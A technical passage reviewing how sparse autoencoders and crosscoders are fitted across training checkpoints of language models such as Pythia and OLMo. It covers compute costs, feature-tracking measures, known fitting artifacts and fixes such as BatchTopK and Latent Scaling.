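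Researchers have started using fixed SAEs while a model trains. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, trained an SAE before reinforcement learning and used its features throughout to estimate which tokens in a solution deserved credit. Average scores on maths and coding tests improved, which suggests that the features stayed informative as the model changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used changes in the features of a base-model SAE to predict emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations. This SAE has only 256 features for activations of about 4,000 entries, so it summarises the activations but can't separate them into many specific features.

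An SAE trained only on the base model has no features for anything the model learns later. To avoid this, Du and colleagues train one SAE per layer on activations pooled from all checkpoints, then apply it unchanged to each checkpoint. They used 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, starting from the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model.

In the late layer that Du and colleagues studied most closely, only about ten features changed greatly. Those that became more active mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps and the edges of formulas. Adding these features' directions to the original model raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers from 5% to 19%, close to the 18% reached with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose much less when they counted correct answers regardless of formatting.

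The SAE's explained variance fell only from 0.479 to 0.461, so a worsening fit is unlikely to explain the changes. But the SAE misses more than half of the variance, and any change there would go unnoticed. Du and colleagues also report a 28% turnover in active features, meaning that 28% of the features active in at least one of the two checkpoints were active in only one. If the same number of features were active at each checkpoint, about 17% of the original ones dropped out.

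Pooling takes very little compute. A single SAE for one layer of Pythia-160M could train on 800 million tokens divided among all 154 checkpoints, about 5.2 million from each. That would take 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the same as one SAE at one checkpoint. But each feature would have only one direction for the whole series. This suits a short period of reinforcement learning, in which directions may barely move. In Pythia's pretraining, where directions turn sharply around step 1,000, a pooled SAE would represent each turn as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

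## Fitting one crosscoder to many checkpoints

Like a pooled SAE, a crosscoder uses one numbered set of features for all checkpoints, but it gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, developed the method at Anthropic to compare the layers of a model, and a model before and after fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues adapted it to pretraining checkpoints. A crosscoder removes the need to match features between checkpoints, but training one takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE of the same width at each checkpoint.

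### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same token through every checkpoint. If xₜ is the activation at checkpoint t, the crosscoder combines all of these activations into a single activation for feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₜ wᵢₜ · xₜ + bᵢ)

A separate decoder then rebuilds the activation at each checkpoint:

x̂ₜ = cₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₜ

The loss is the SAE loss, added up over checkpoints:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢₜ‖

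The feature activation fᵢ has no subscript t, so it is the same at every checkpoint. Only the decoder direction dᵢₜ changes. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on some token and the following directions at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Decoder direction | Decoder norm | Added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | (0.05, 0) |
| Step 2,000 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (1.5, 2) |
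| Step 143,000 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 5) |

The feature is almost absent at step 512, present at half strength at step 2,000 and fully formed by the end. Its direction also changes between the last two checkpoints, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the two directions.

The decoder norm can measure a feature's strength because training pushes the norm towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is missing. Adding a vector that the checkpoint's activations don't contain would increase both the reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty. Plotting the norm against training steps therefore shows when a feature forms, grows and fades.

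In a crosscoder fitted to many checkpoints, a feature counts as the same at two checkpoints if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction has changed completely. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that required the same direction. In Pythia, feature directions turn by almost 90° around step 1,000, so a definition based on direction would count most features as two separate features.

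The penalty adds a feature's norms across checkpoints, but it could instead take the square root of the sum of their squares. If a feature has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint and its norm at a second rises from 0 to 0.1, the sum rises by 0.1 but the square root rises by only 0.005. The sum therefore penalizes weak traces of a feature much more, which helps to separate features that exist at only some checkpoints. It also causes some of the errors described below.

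Ge and colleagues made three changes that affect how to read the norms:

- A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its norm there exceeds a learned threshold. This keeps features from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints, but absent features keep a small positive norm. That is why their measure of lifetime ignores norms below 0.3.
- The penalty uses the function tanh, which levels off at 1, so strong activations cost little more than moderate ones. An extra term discourages features that are active very often.
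- They rescale the activations so that every checkpoint has the same average length. A norm therefore measures a feature's strength relative to everything else in the activation.

Early in the training of a GPT-2 model, vectors that encode each token's position made up most of the activation's length. Because of the rescaling, features already present in the random network had low norms at the start and peaked later, so a rising norm can mean that another part of the activation has shrunk.

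### One numbering for the same compute

With 32 checkpoints, a crosscoder has as many weights as 32 SAEs of the same width. The widest one that Ge and colleagues trained has 98,304 features and covers one layer of Pythia-160M. It has 2 × 768 × 98,304 × 32 = 4.8 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the language model. With 800 million tokens, the compute is

- 32 × 2 × (1.6 × 10⁸) × (8 × 10⁸) = 8.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for running the checkpoints;
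- 6 × (4.8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training the crosscoder.

The total is about 11% of the compute used for pretraining. Crosscoders for all 12 layers could share the forward passes, but would still take 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about as much as pretraining.

| | 32 separate SAEs | Crosscoder, 32 checkpoints | Crosscoder, 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in total | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion | 23 billion |
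| Compute for one layer ÷ pretraining | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Memory needed at once for training | 2.4 gigabytes | 77 gigabytes | 372 gigabytes |
| 16-bit activations stored at once | 1.2 terabytes | 39 terabytes | 189 terabytes |
| Features to label | 3.1 million | 98,304 | 98,304 |

The memory row is based on 16 bytes per weight, as in the earlier examples. The storage figure for separate SAEs applies if the researcher deletes each checkpoint's activations before collecting the next.

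The crosscoder saves a lot of work only in labelling. Each feature has a single set of most active texts, so one label covers all 32 checkpoints. But memory and storage requirements rise by a factor of 32, because all the checkpoints must be available at once.

At 77 gigabytes, the crosscoder would nearly fill an A100 before processing any data. Ge and colleagues therefore divide the checkpoints among GPUs. With eight GPUs, each one would hold the encoders and decoders for four checkpoints, which takes about 10 gigabytes. Training on a batch then works as follows:

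1. Each GPU reads the activations for its own four checkpoints and computes their part of the encoder sum.
2. The GPUs add their parts together, so that all of them have the same feature activations.
3. Each GPU rebuilds the activations for its own checkpoints.

Each GPU needs to read only its own activations from disk, but the GPUs have to exchange one number per feature per token, or about 200 million numbers for a batch of 2,048 tokens. Dividing the work this way reduces the memory per GPU but not the total compute. Ge and colleagues state that memory and compute grow linearly with the number of checkpoints, which limits how closely they can follow training.

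For small models, a researcher could avoid the 39 terabytes of storage by running all the checkpoints side by side and feeding their activations straight to the crosscoder. In 16-bit format, 32 copies of Pythia-160M take up about 10 gigabytes, while 32 copies of Pythia-6.9B would take up about 440. Analysing fewer checkpoints also helps. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on Pythia-160M with 16 checkpoints, half the original number, and saw nearly the same overall pattern, but in less detail.

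Results from crosscoders trained across layers suggest that a crosscoder may need more compute than separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for all 18 layers of a model with 18 separate SAEs, choosing the best width for each compute budget. At large budgets, the crosscoder took about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, although it described the whole model with far fewer features. Limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers saved compute but worsened the loss roughly in proportion, so no window size stood out as a good compromise. Limiting features to a window of checkpoints might work better or worse, since one layer at two checkpoints may have more in common than two layers of one model.

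### How well the crosscoder fits each checkpoint

A crosscoder has to represent features from all of training in one dictionary, so it could fit some checkpoints badly. To check, Ge and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE at each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder and the SAEs had similar explained variance and L0 at every checkpoint. At the final one, the crosscoder did slightly better than the SAEs across a range of settings. So a poor fit at particular checkpoints probably doesn't explain the main changes they report.

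This seems to conflict with the twofold disadvantage that Lindsey and colleagues found, but Ge and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width at one training budget, used a different penalty, and worked with checkpoints instead of layers.

Ge and colleagues used the probes described earlier, one for each feature at each checkpoint, to test whether the decoder norm is a good measure of a feature's strength. If it is, the probe's error should be low where the norm is high. The correlation between error and norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

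That is good evidence that norms follow a feature's general rise and fall, but weaker evidence that they give its exact timing. One large change around step 1,000 could produce a high correlation even if the norm and the probe placed a feature's first appearance at different checkpoints. The test also used the narrowest dictionary, which has a sixteenth as many features as the widest. And because the crosscoder supplied the labels, the probes can't show whether a feature stands for one thing or several.

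Even a random network has token-level features, so a high norm at step 0 doesn't mean the model has learned anything. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features exist from the start.

### What changes around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues gave every checkpoint's decoder the same initial directions, which should favour similar directions across checkpoints after fitting. The feature directions still turned sharply, which makes the turn more convincing. The directions rotated more slowly at later checkpoints, and those at the final checkpoint still resembled those from just after the turn.

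Most features that form during training start forming around step 1,000, but the language model's loss falls fastest before then. To find out what the model learns in that earlier period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions soon matched both closely, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using those frequencies alone. The researchers conclude that the model first learns simple statistics and then improves further by forming features.

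As further evidence, they measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² ÷ Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two features with the same direction and norm score ½ each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the number of dimensions in Pythia-160M's activations. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compressed its original features to make room for new ones. The percentage was lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because its dictionary was narrower, so the dip and recovery are more meaningful than the 70% figure.

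Features formed at different points in training, some abruptly and others gradually. Features that respond to the preceding token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, before the induction features that depend on previous-token information. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, and features it rated as more complex tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

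Ge and colleagues also traced which features help the model choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. Later features marked the phrase between the subject and the verb, and the end of that phrase. Different features contributed most at different points in training. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance on every task they tested. Keeping only those features usually preserved performance, but not when the model had to name the recipient of a gift.

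The two-phase pattern also appeared in two more Pythia-160M models trained with different seeds, in the GPT-2 model, and in a crosscoder trained on a different text dataset. These repetitions make the overall timeline credible, but they don't show that a particular feature would have the same history in a second crosscoder.

### Tracking what a feature does for the model

Bayazit and colleagues trained much smaller crosscoders, with 16,384 features, on 400 million tokens and only two or three checkpoints at a time. A three-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia-1B has about 200 million weights. Training it, including the forward passes through the checkpoints, takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.16% of the model's pretraining compute.

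To measure what the crosscoders miss, they replaced a layer's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions and recorded how much the model's loss rose. These are the average increases for the triplets over three seeds.

| Model | Checkpoints, in billions of training tokens | Rise at first | Rise at second | Rise at third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1, 4, 286 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 4, 33, 3,048 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
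| BLOOM-1B | 6, 55, 341 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Bayazit and colleagues describe the rise as mostly below 0.2, but it is well above that for the finished Pythia and OLMo models. If the unit is nats, as is usual, a rise of 0.54 means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 1.7 on average. Predictions at early checkpoints can get worse by less, because they are already poor. Even so, the crosscoder leaves out much of what the finished Pythia model uses, and the analysis may miss features that form late.

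#### Relative indirect effect

A decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present, but not whether the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement. For a sentence opening with one right and one wrong verb, they calculate

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

The feature's indirect effect (IE) is the amount by which m rises when they set the feature to zero. A positive value means that the feature was helping the model choose correctly. Doing this separately for 16,384 features would take too many runs, so they estimate all the effects together from gradients at ten points between the feature's normal activation and zero. The relative indirect effect, RelIE, is one checkpoint's share of the total:

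RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| ÷ Σₛ |IEₛ|

In the Pythia-1B triplet, feature 7489 activates on the singular noun "woman". The model's reliance on it fell and then partly recovered, with its share going from 0.55 at 1 billion training tokens to 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion.

The two-checkpoint crosscoders support the first part of this history. In the crosscoder for 128 million and 1 billion tokens, 83% of the effect of a "woman" feature comes at the later checkpoint, compared with 28% in the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion. The triplet gives 15% for the comparison between 1 and 4 billion, so the crosscoders show the same direction of change but differ on its size.

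The "woman" feature is number 4118 in one pair, 3737 in the other and 7489 in the triplet. A crosscoder's feature numbers apply only to the checkpoints it was trained on, so anyone combining several crosscoders has to match their features. The labels make that easy here, but most features don't correspond to a single word.

Other features in the triplet show the model moving towards broader categories. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", has 68% of its effect at 4 billion tokens, while one for prepositions has 99% of its effect at the end of training. The model seems to have kept reorganising how it solved the task even though its accuracy barely changed between those two checkpoints.

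RelIE can mislead because it ignores the size and sign of an effect. If a feature hurts at one checkpoint by raising m by 0.2 and helps at another by lowering m by 0.2, it gets a share of 0.5 at each. The shares are best read alongside the effects, which Bayazit and colleagues plot for the most important features.

They also removed the top ten features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints with the predictions from RelIE and decoder norms. On Pythia-1B, the average rank correlation was 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for the norms; on OLMo-1B, it was 0.952 and 0.843. RelIE estimates the effect of this same removal, so its high score mainly shows that the gradient estimate works. The correlation for the norms was only 0.316 in one Pythia comparison, so norms alone don't reliably show when a feature starts to matter.

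The same measure showed that languages in BLOOM-1B came to share features. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features for agreement in each language and counted how many the languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones were for punctuation. Inaba and colleagues used separate SAEs on a model trained on English and Japanese and found a similar dip and recovery in overlap.

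### Merged and split features

A shared number is useful only if it refers to the same feature at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues consider two ways this could fail.

A crosscoder might merge unrelated features from different checkpoints. Suppose one feature represented "cat" early in training and "dog" later. Because all checkpoints share the same feature activations, the feature would be active on both words at every checkpoint and would add the wrong vector for one of them. That would worsen the reconstruction, and the feature's most active texts would mix the two words. Ge and colleagues say their features are too consistent for this to be happening.

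The argument is convincing for features active on different tokens. It is weaker when the tokens mostly overlap, because merging the features then carries little penalty. The argument also implies that a crosscoder can't properly represent a feature whose meaning changes. In SAE-Track, the feature for "firm" lost the sense in "hold firm" and kept the business sense. A crosscoder would probably need two features for this, one that lasts and one that fades. A researcher would then report that a feature had died, where SAE-Track reports that a feature changed meaning.

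A related problem is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an older one that has started to respond to different text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) list this among the method's unsolved limitations in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

The opposite failure is to split one lasting feature into several. Ge and colleagues argue that this would waste space in the dictionary, but they found cases of it. Features 66688, 53542 and 42307 in their widest dictionary all respond to long passages of repeated text, and each is present for one continuous period that doesn't overlap with the others. Counting births and deaths would suggest that the model lost this feature twice and learned a new one each time.

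To see how common this was for the repeated-text concept, they looked for similar decoder directions in dictionaries of different widths. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one such feature, whatever the width, but wider dictionaries used more features in total to cover all of training.

This is partly because the penalty is a sum over checkpoints, so one feature that lasts for 32 checkpoints incurs the same penalty as two equally strong features that last for 16 each. Only the dictionary's limited size discourages splitting, and a wider dictionary has more room for split features. Widening the dictionary therefore improves reconstruction but makes feature lifetimes less reliable.

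Ge and colleagues describe such splits as rare and found them mostly among very frequently active features. Their search required a cosine similarity above 0.7, so it would have missed a split at the turn around step 1,000. Still, the long lifetimes they report suggest that most features formed after the turn did not split. A more direct test would be to search for pairs of features that are active on the same tokens but have high norms at different checkpoints. This needs no further training, because each feature has one list of activations for the whole run.

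### Shared features that look specific to one model

Minder and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with the standard penalty and classed 3,176 features as "chat-only" because each feature's decoder norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. Most of these features were also present in the base model. The standard penalty can cause this error in two ways.

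**Shrinkage.** The penalty can reduce a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a feature should add a vector of length c at some checkpoint. If the crosscoder adds length u instead, the loss from this feature is

(c − u)² + λu

which is smallest at u = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ at 1, a true contribution of 5 becomes 4.5, and one of 0.4 disappears. Suppose a feature grows gradually over five checkpoints, with contributions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The crosscoder would show 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.1. The feature would seem to appear at the fourth checkpoint, later and more suddenly than it really did.

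**Decoupling.** The penalty is also the same whether a shared feature is represented once or split into two model-specific features. A feature with activation f and a norm of 1 in both models adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two separate features with activation f, each with a norm of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also add f + f = 2f. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, one base-only and one chat-only, pointing in exactly the same direction. This may also be why Ge and colleagues saw features split over time.

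#### Testing for false differences

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's direction d in the chat model and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations h:

β = Σₓ f(x) (d · h(x)) ÷ (‖d‖² Σₓ f(x)²)

They divide this by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Applying the test to the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, where the crosscoder has left the feature out of the reconstruction. Applying it to the reconstruction detects decoupling, where other features have taken the feature's place.

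The test should work well between checkpoints late in training, but not across the turn at step 1,000. It checks for the later direction in the earlier activations, so a feature that had turned by 90° would seem absent even if it had been there all along. Ge and colleagues' probes don't have this weakness, because each one learns its direction from its own checkpoint. If a probe detects a feature well at a checkpoint where the norm is near zero, the feature probably formed earlier than the norm suggests.

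Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, so both errors could affect their results. RelIE doesn't avoid them, since a feature whose norm has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint also has no measured effect there. Ge and colleagues' tanh penalty penalizes strong activations less, but tanh is almost equal to its input for small values, so it pushes weak contributions towards zero much as the standard penalty does. Minder and colleagues tested pairs of models, so the size of the errors across a series of pretraining checkpoints is unknown.

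### Changes that reduce the errors

Minder and colleagues recommend fixing this with BatchTopK, which has no norm penalty to push weak contributions to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature, because two features would take up two of the limited places in each batch instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the Latent Scaling test.

They were also more useful for explaining the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features by how specific to the chat model they were, as estimated from their norms. They then added each half of the ranking to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close its predictions came to the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each reply, and adding the bottom half closed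 6%. With the standard penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses BatchTopK for this reason. It measures how much a feature belongs to each of several models by that model's share of the feature's decoder norm. This measure would extend naturally to checkpoints.

BatchTopK may cause a different problem with many checkpoints. It ranks features by their activation multiplied by the sum of their norms across checkpoints. A feature with a norm of 1 at all 32 checkpoints has a sum of 32, while one that lasts for only two checkpoints has a sum of 2, so the short-lived feature would need an activation 16 times as strong to rank equally. With two models, the disadvantage is at most twofold. A researcher looking for temporary features could train a few small crosscoders on neighbouring checkpoints, but would then have to match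 features between them.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with another fix, which reserves some features for what the models have in common. These shared features have the same decoder direction in every model and a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the others'. They absorb the common structure, so the remaining features are more likely to be model-specific. This fix suits late-training checkpoints better than a whole pretraining run, because a fixed decoder direction can't follow a feature when its direction changes at step 1,000.

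None of these changes removes the effect of the crosscoder's own seed. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to follow an image model through five tasks learned one after another. Falling decoder norms suggested that features from earlier tasks were fading. They repeated the study on four training runs of the model, with one crosscoder per run, but caution that they haven't tested how much their conclusions depend on the crosscoder.

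Training a second crosscoder on the same activations would provide that test and, for one layer of Pythia-160M, raise the compute from 11% to 19% of pretraining. The researcher would match features once, between two dictionaries that cover the same checkpoints, and could then see which features have the same history in both.

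## Fitting a dictionary to the weights instead of the activations

A crosscoder trained on activations needs text, forward passes through every checkpoint, and usually terabytes of storage. In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues avoid all three by fitting a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Each token's row stays in the same position in this matrix throughout training while its values change, so the row's values at 32 checkpoints can replace an activation recorded at each one.

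### Rebuilding one token's row

The method treats each row in four steps:

1. **Centring and scaling.** At each checkpoint, subtract the average row from every row, then divide all entries by one number, their typical size. Adding the same vector to every row raises all tokens' scores equally and changes no prediction, so the average row carries no useful information. Dividing by the typical size keeps checkpoints with large weights from dominating the fit.
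2. **Shared code.** Combine token v's normalised rows xₜ(v) from all checkpoints into one number per feature: fᵢ(v) = Σₜ (wᵢₜ · xₜ(v) + bᵢₜ).
3. **Gate.** Use feature i at checkpoint t only if fᵢ(v) × ‖dᵢₜ‖ exceeds the feature's learned threshold.
4. **Decoder.** Add up fᵢ(v) dᵢₜ over the features that pass the gate, plus a constant vector for that checkpoint. Then undo the scaling and centring.

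Suppose the row for "keys" at step 1,000 is (0.5, 0.1), the average row is (0.2, −0.3) and the typical size is 0.25. Subtracting the average row and dividing by the typical size gives the normalised row, (0.3, 0.4) ÷ 0.25 = (1.2, 1.6). A feature with code 5 for "keys" and decoder direction (0.24, 0.32) rebuilds the normalised row exactly. Multiplying by 0.25 and adding the average row then recovers the original row, (0.5, 0.1).

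The gate lets a feature gain or lose tokens during training, even though each token has only one code for the whole run. With a threshold of 0.5, the same feature might behave as follows.

| | Step 128 | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "keys" (code 5) | 0.25, off | 2, on | 3, on |
| "doors" (code 1) | 0.05, off | 0.4, off | 0.6, on |

Each feature describes a group of tokens and a direction their rows share. When the model's last activation points in that direction, the scores of all the tokens in the group rise. A researcher can get a first idea of what a feature means by listing its strongest tokens. The dictionary also covers every token in the vocabulary, including rare ones that a text sample might not contain.

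### What the method saves

Pythia-160M has 50,304 rows, Pythia-6.9B has 50,432 and OLMo-2-7B has 100,352. He et al. make 300 passes over the rows, so a Pythia dictionary processes about 15 million examples, while Ge et al. used 800 million tokens. The table uses the earlier cost formula to compare the weight dictionary with an activation crosscoder of the same width at the last layer.

| | 160M, weights | 160M, activations | 6.9B, weights | 6.9B, activations |
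|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 24,576 | 24,576 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Weights in the dictionary | 1.21 billion | 1.21 billion | 8.59 billion | 8.59 billion |
| Running the checkpoints (FLOPs) | 0 | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the dictionary (FLOPs) | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Data to store | 5 gigabytes | 39 terabytes | 26 gigabytes | 210 terabytes |

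Fitting the weights takes about 130 times fewer FLOPs for the smaller model and 500 times fewer for the larger.

The saving in time is smaller. He et al. report 4 to 24 GPU-hours for the Pythia-160M fits, up to 12 for Pythia-1B, and 16 to 32 for each fit to Pythia-6.9B or OLMo-2-7B, excluding the time to extract the matrices from the checkpoints. The Pythia-6.9B figure implies only 7 to 14 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU, perhaps partly because the dictionaries train in 32-bit precision. At the GPU speeds estimated earlier, the activation crosscoders would take roughly 700 to 1,800 GPU-hours for Pythia-6.9B but only 24 to 63 for Pythia-160M, so fitting the dictionary to the weights may save little time for the smaller model.

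The dictionary doesn't get smaller, because each checkpoint still has its own encoder and decoder. The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has more weights than the model, and at 16 bytes per weight, training it takes about 137 gigabytes of memory. He et al. split the work among four GPUs. According to their release page, *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution*, the full set of files is about 180 gigabytes.

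### Comparison with separate SAEs

On Pythia-160M, He and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on the matrix at each of the 32 checkpoints and several SAEs on the final matrix alone.

| Dictionary | Width | Weights | Explained variance | Features active per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 403 million | 0.776 | 204 (2.5%) |
| 32 separate SAEs | 8,192 | 403 million in total | 0.729–0.824 | 925–1,150 (11–14%) |
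| Final-checkpoint SAE | 8,192 | 12.6 million | 0.793 | 1,088 (13%) |
| Shared, 32 checkpoints | 24,576 | 1.21 billion | 0.920 | 287 (1.2%) |
| Final-checkpoint SAE | 32,768 | 50.4 million | 0.924 | 3,424 (10%) |

At equal width, the shared dictionary has as many weights as the 32 SAEs combined and fits each checkpoint almost as well, with about a fifth as many active features. The final-checkpoint SAE is far smaller and fits the matrix it was trained on, but it fails on early checkpoints because one fixed set of directions can't fit both the nearly random early rows and the final ones.

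The separate SAEs are a weak baseline, though. A row of Pythia-160M has 768 entries, so an SAE that uses 925 or more features to describe it is hardly sparse. The SAEs also trained for 100 passes instead of 300. The comparison doesn't show how well they would do if limited to 204 features per row.

Explained variance is also hard to interpret here because the dictionary could partly memorise the matrices. The 32 matrices of Pythia-160M contain 1.24 billion numbers, about as many as the wider dictionary has weights. The separate SAE at step 0 explains 73% of the variance in a matrix that is still random. The shared dictionary stays within 0.1 of the separate SAEs at every checkpoint, so it explains at least 63% at step 0. A score at that level can therefore come from the dictionary's capacity alone. He and colleagues point out that they measured explained variance on the rows used in the fit.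 Leaving a tenth of the tokens out of the fit would show how much of the score carries over to new rows.

### Reconstructing unseen checkpoints

He and colleagues tested the dictionary on checkpoints it had not been fitted to. They chose eight of Pythia's 122 unused checkpoints, from step 10,000 to step 123,000. For each one, they built an encoder and decoder by averaging the weights of those at the two nearest fitted checkpoints, in proportions set by its position between them on a logarithmic scale. For step 10,000, they combined 76% of the step 9,000 weights with 24% of the step 14,000 weights. They then reconstructed each unseen matrix without further training.

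For the narrower Pythia-160M dictionary, explained variance was within 0.011 of the level at fitted checkpoints in all eight cases. For Pythia-1B, it was within 0.01 at the six checkpoints up to step 93,000. The exceptions were steps 113,000 and 123,000, on either side of the anomalous checkpoint at step 116,000. A researcher could therefore add a late checkpoint to the series with almost no extra compute, as long as the neighbouring checkpoints are normal.

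The test is easier than it may seem because each token's code still includes its rows from all 32 fitted checkpoints, and the unseen row adds only one more term. The matrix also changes smoothly late in training. On Pythia-160M, averaging the two neighbouring matrices reconstructed the unseen one better than the dictionary did.

The dictionary remains untested on early training because it was fitted to all 20 public Pythia checkpoints before step 10,000. These span the period between steps 512 and 1,600, when the matrix reorganises most. Refitting the dictionary without step 1,000 and reconstructing that checkpoint from steps 512 and 2,000 would be a much harder test, and would take at most 24 GPU-hours on Pythia-160M. The release page also lists a Pythia-160M dictionary fitted to only 16 checkpoints, which may already leave some early ones free for testing.

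### Leaving out the earliest checkpoints

The most important check is on how features change over training. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24.1% of features are early-decaying, meaning that a feature's decoder norm peaks by step 128 and its highest norm from step 3,000 onward is lower than that early peak by at least 30% of the feature's overall maximum. OLMo-2-7B has few such features, but its first checkpoint in the analysis is step 150, so the difference could come from the models or from the missing early checkpoints.

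To find out, He and colleagues fitted a second dictionary to the same Pythia-1B model, again with 32 checkpoints but starting at step 256. The later checkpoints were the same as before. The researchers compared the two dictionaries using three definitions, two of which use the share of tokens on which a feature is active instead of its decoder norm.

| Definition of an early feature | Main dictionary | Starting at step 256 |
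|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm peaks early, then decays | 24.1% | 0.02% |
| Share of tokens peaks by step 1,000 and ends below half its peak | 6.5% | 0.012% |
| Share of tokens is clearly higher up to step 1,000 than after step 14,000 | 41.0% | 0.057% |

By the first definition, about 5,900 early-decaying features became about five.

The fit had changed, and the second dictionary's later start alone can't account for the difference. In the main dictionary, features that peak by step 128 keep nearly all of their strength until step 256, and most of their decline happens by step 3,000. The second dictionary covers the whole period between those two steps. When He and colleagues reclassified the main dictionary's features using only their norms from step 256 onward, 25.4% were still early-decaying.

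A likely cause is the number of nearly identical checkpoints at the start. Nine of the 32 checkpoints in the main schedule fall at or before step 128, so more than a quarter of the reconstruction loss comes from them. For Pythia-160M, the release page gives the same explained variance and L0 for the separate SAEs at all nine, which suggests that the matrix has hardly changed by then. Training a joint dictionary therefore strongly favors features that rebuild these random rows, and those features fade as the rows move away from their initial values. The page also lists what appears to be the late-starting dictionary, which explains slightly more variance than the main one (0.884 instead of 0.861) with about half as many active features per row (264 instead of 517). This is consistent with it no longer having to rebuild random rows.

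The test doesn't prove that early-decaying features are false, because the rows do move away from their starting values and both dictionaries may be reasonable descriptions of that movement. Pythia and OLMo also still differ. In the late-starting dictionary, 91% of features peak at the first checkpoint and never fall below half of that peak, while most OLMo-2-7B features peak late.

For any jointly fitted dictionary, though, a feature's history depends on which checkpoints were in the fit as well as on the model. Ge and colleagues fitted their activation crosscoders to the same 32 Pythia steps, so their group of slowly decaying features from the random network needs the same check. Random networks do contain token-level features, which gives the group some independent support, but the gradual decay could depend on the nine earliest checkpoints. Fitting a late-starting crosscoder with 24,576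 features to one layer of Pythia-160M would take about 5% of the model's pretraining compute.

#### Results that depend less on the fit

Width and sparsity also affect feature histories. Across the Pythia-160M fits, the share of features that decay early ranged from about 7% to 46%, and the share that persist throughout training ranged from under 1% to 83%. With the same settings, the shares differed by no more than about one percentage point between seeds. A result that holds across seeds may therefore not hold under different settings, so He and colleagues treat the shares as qualitative.

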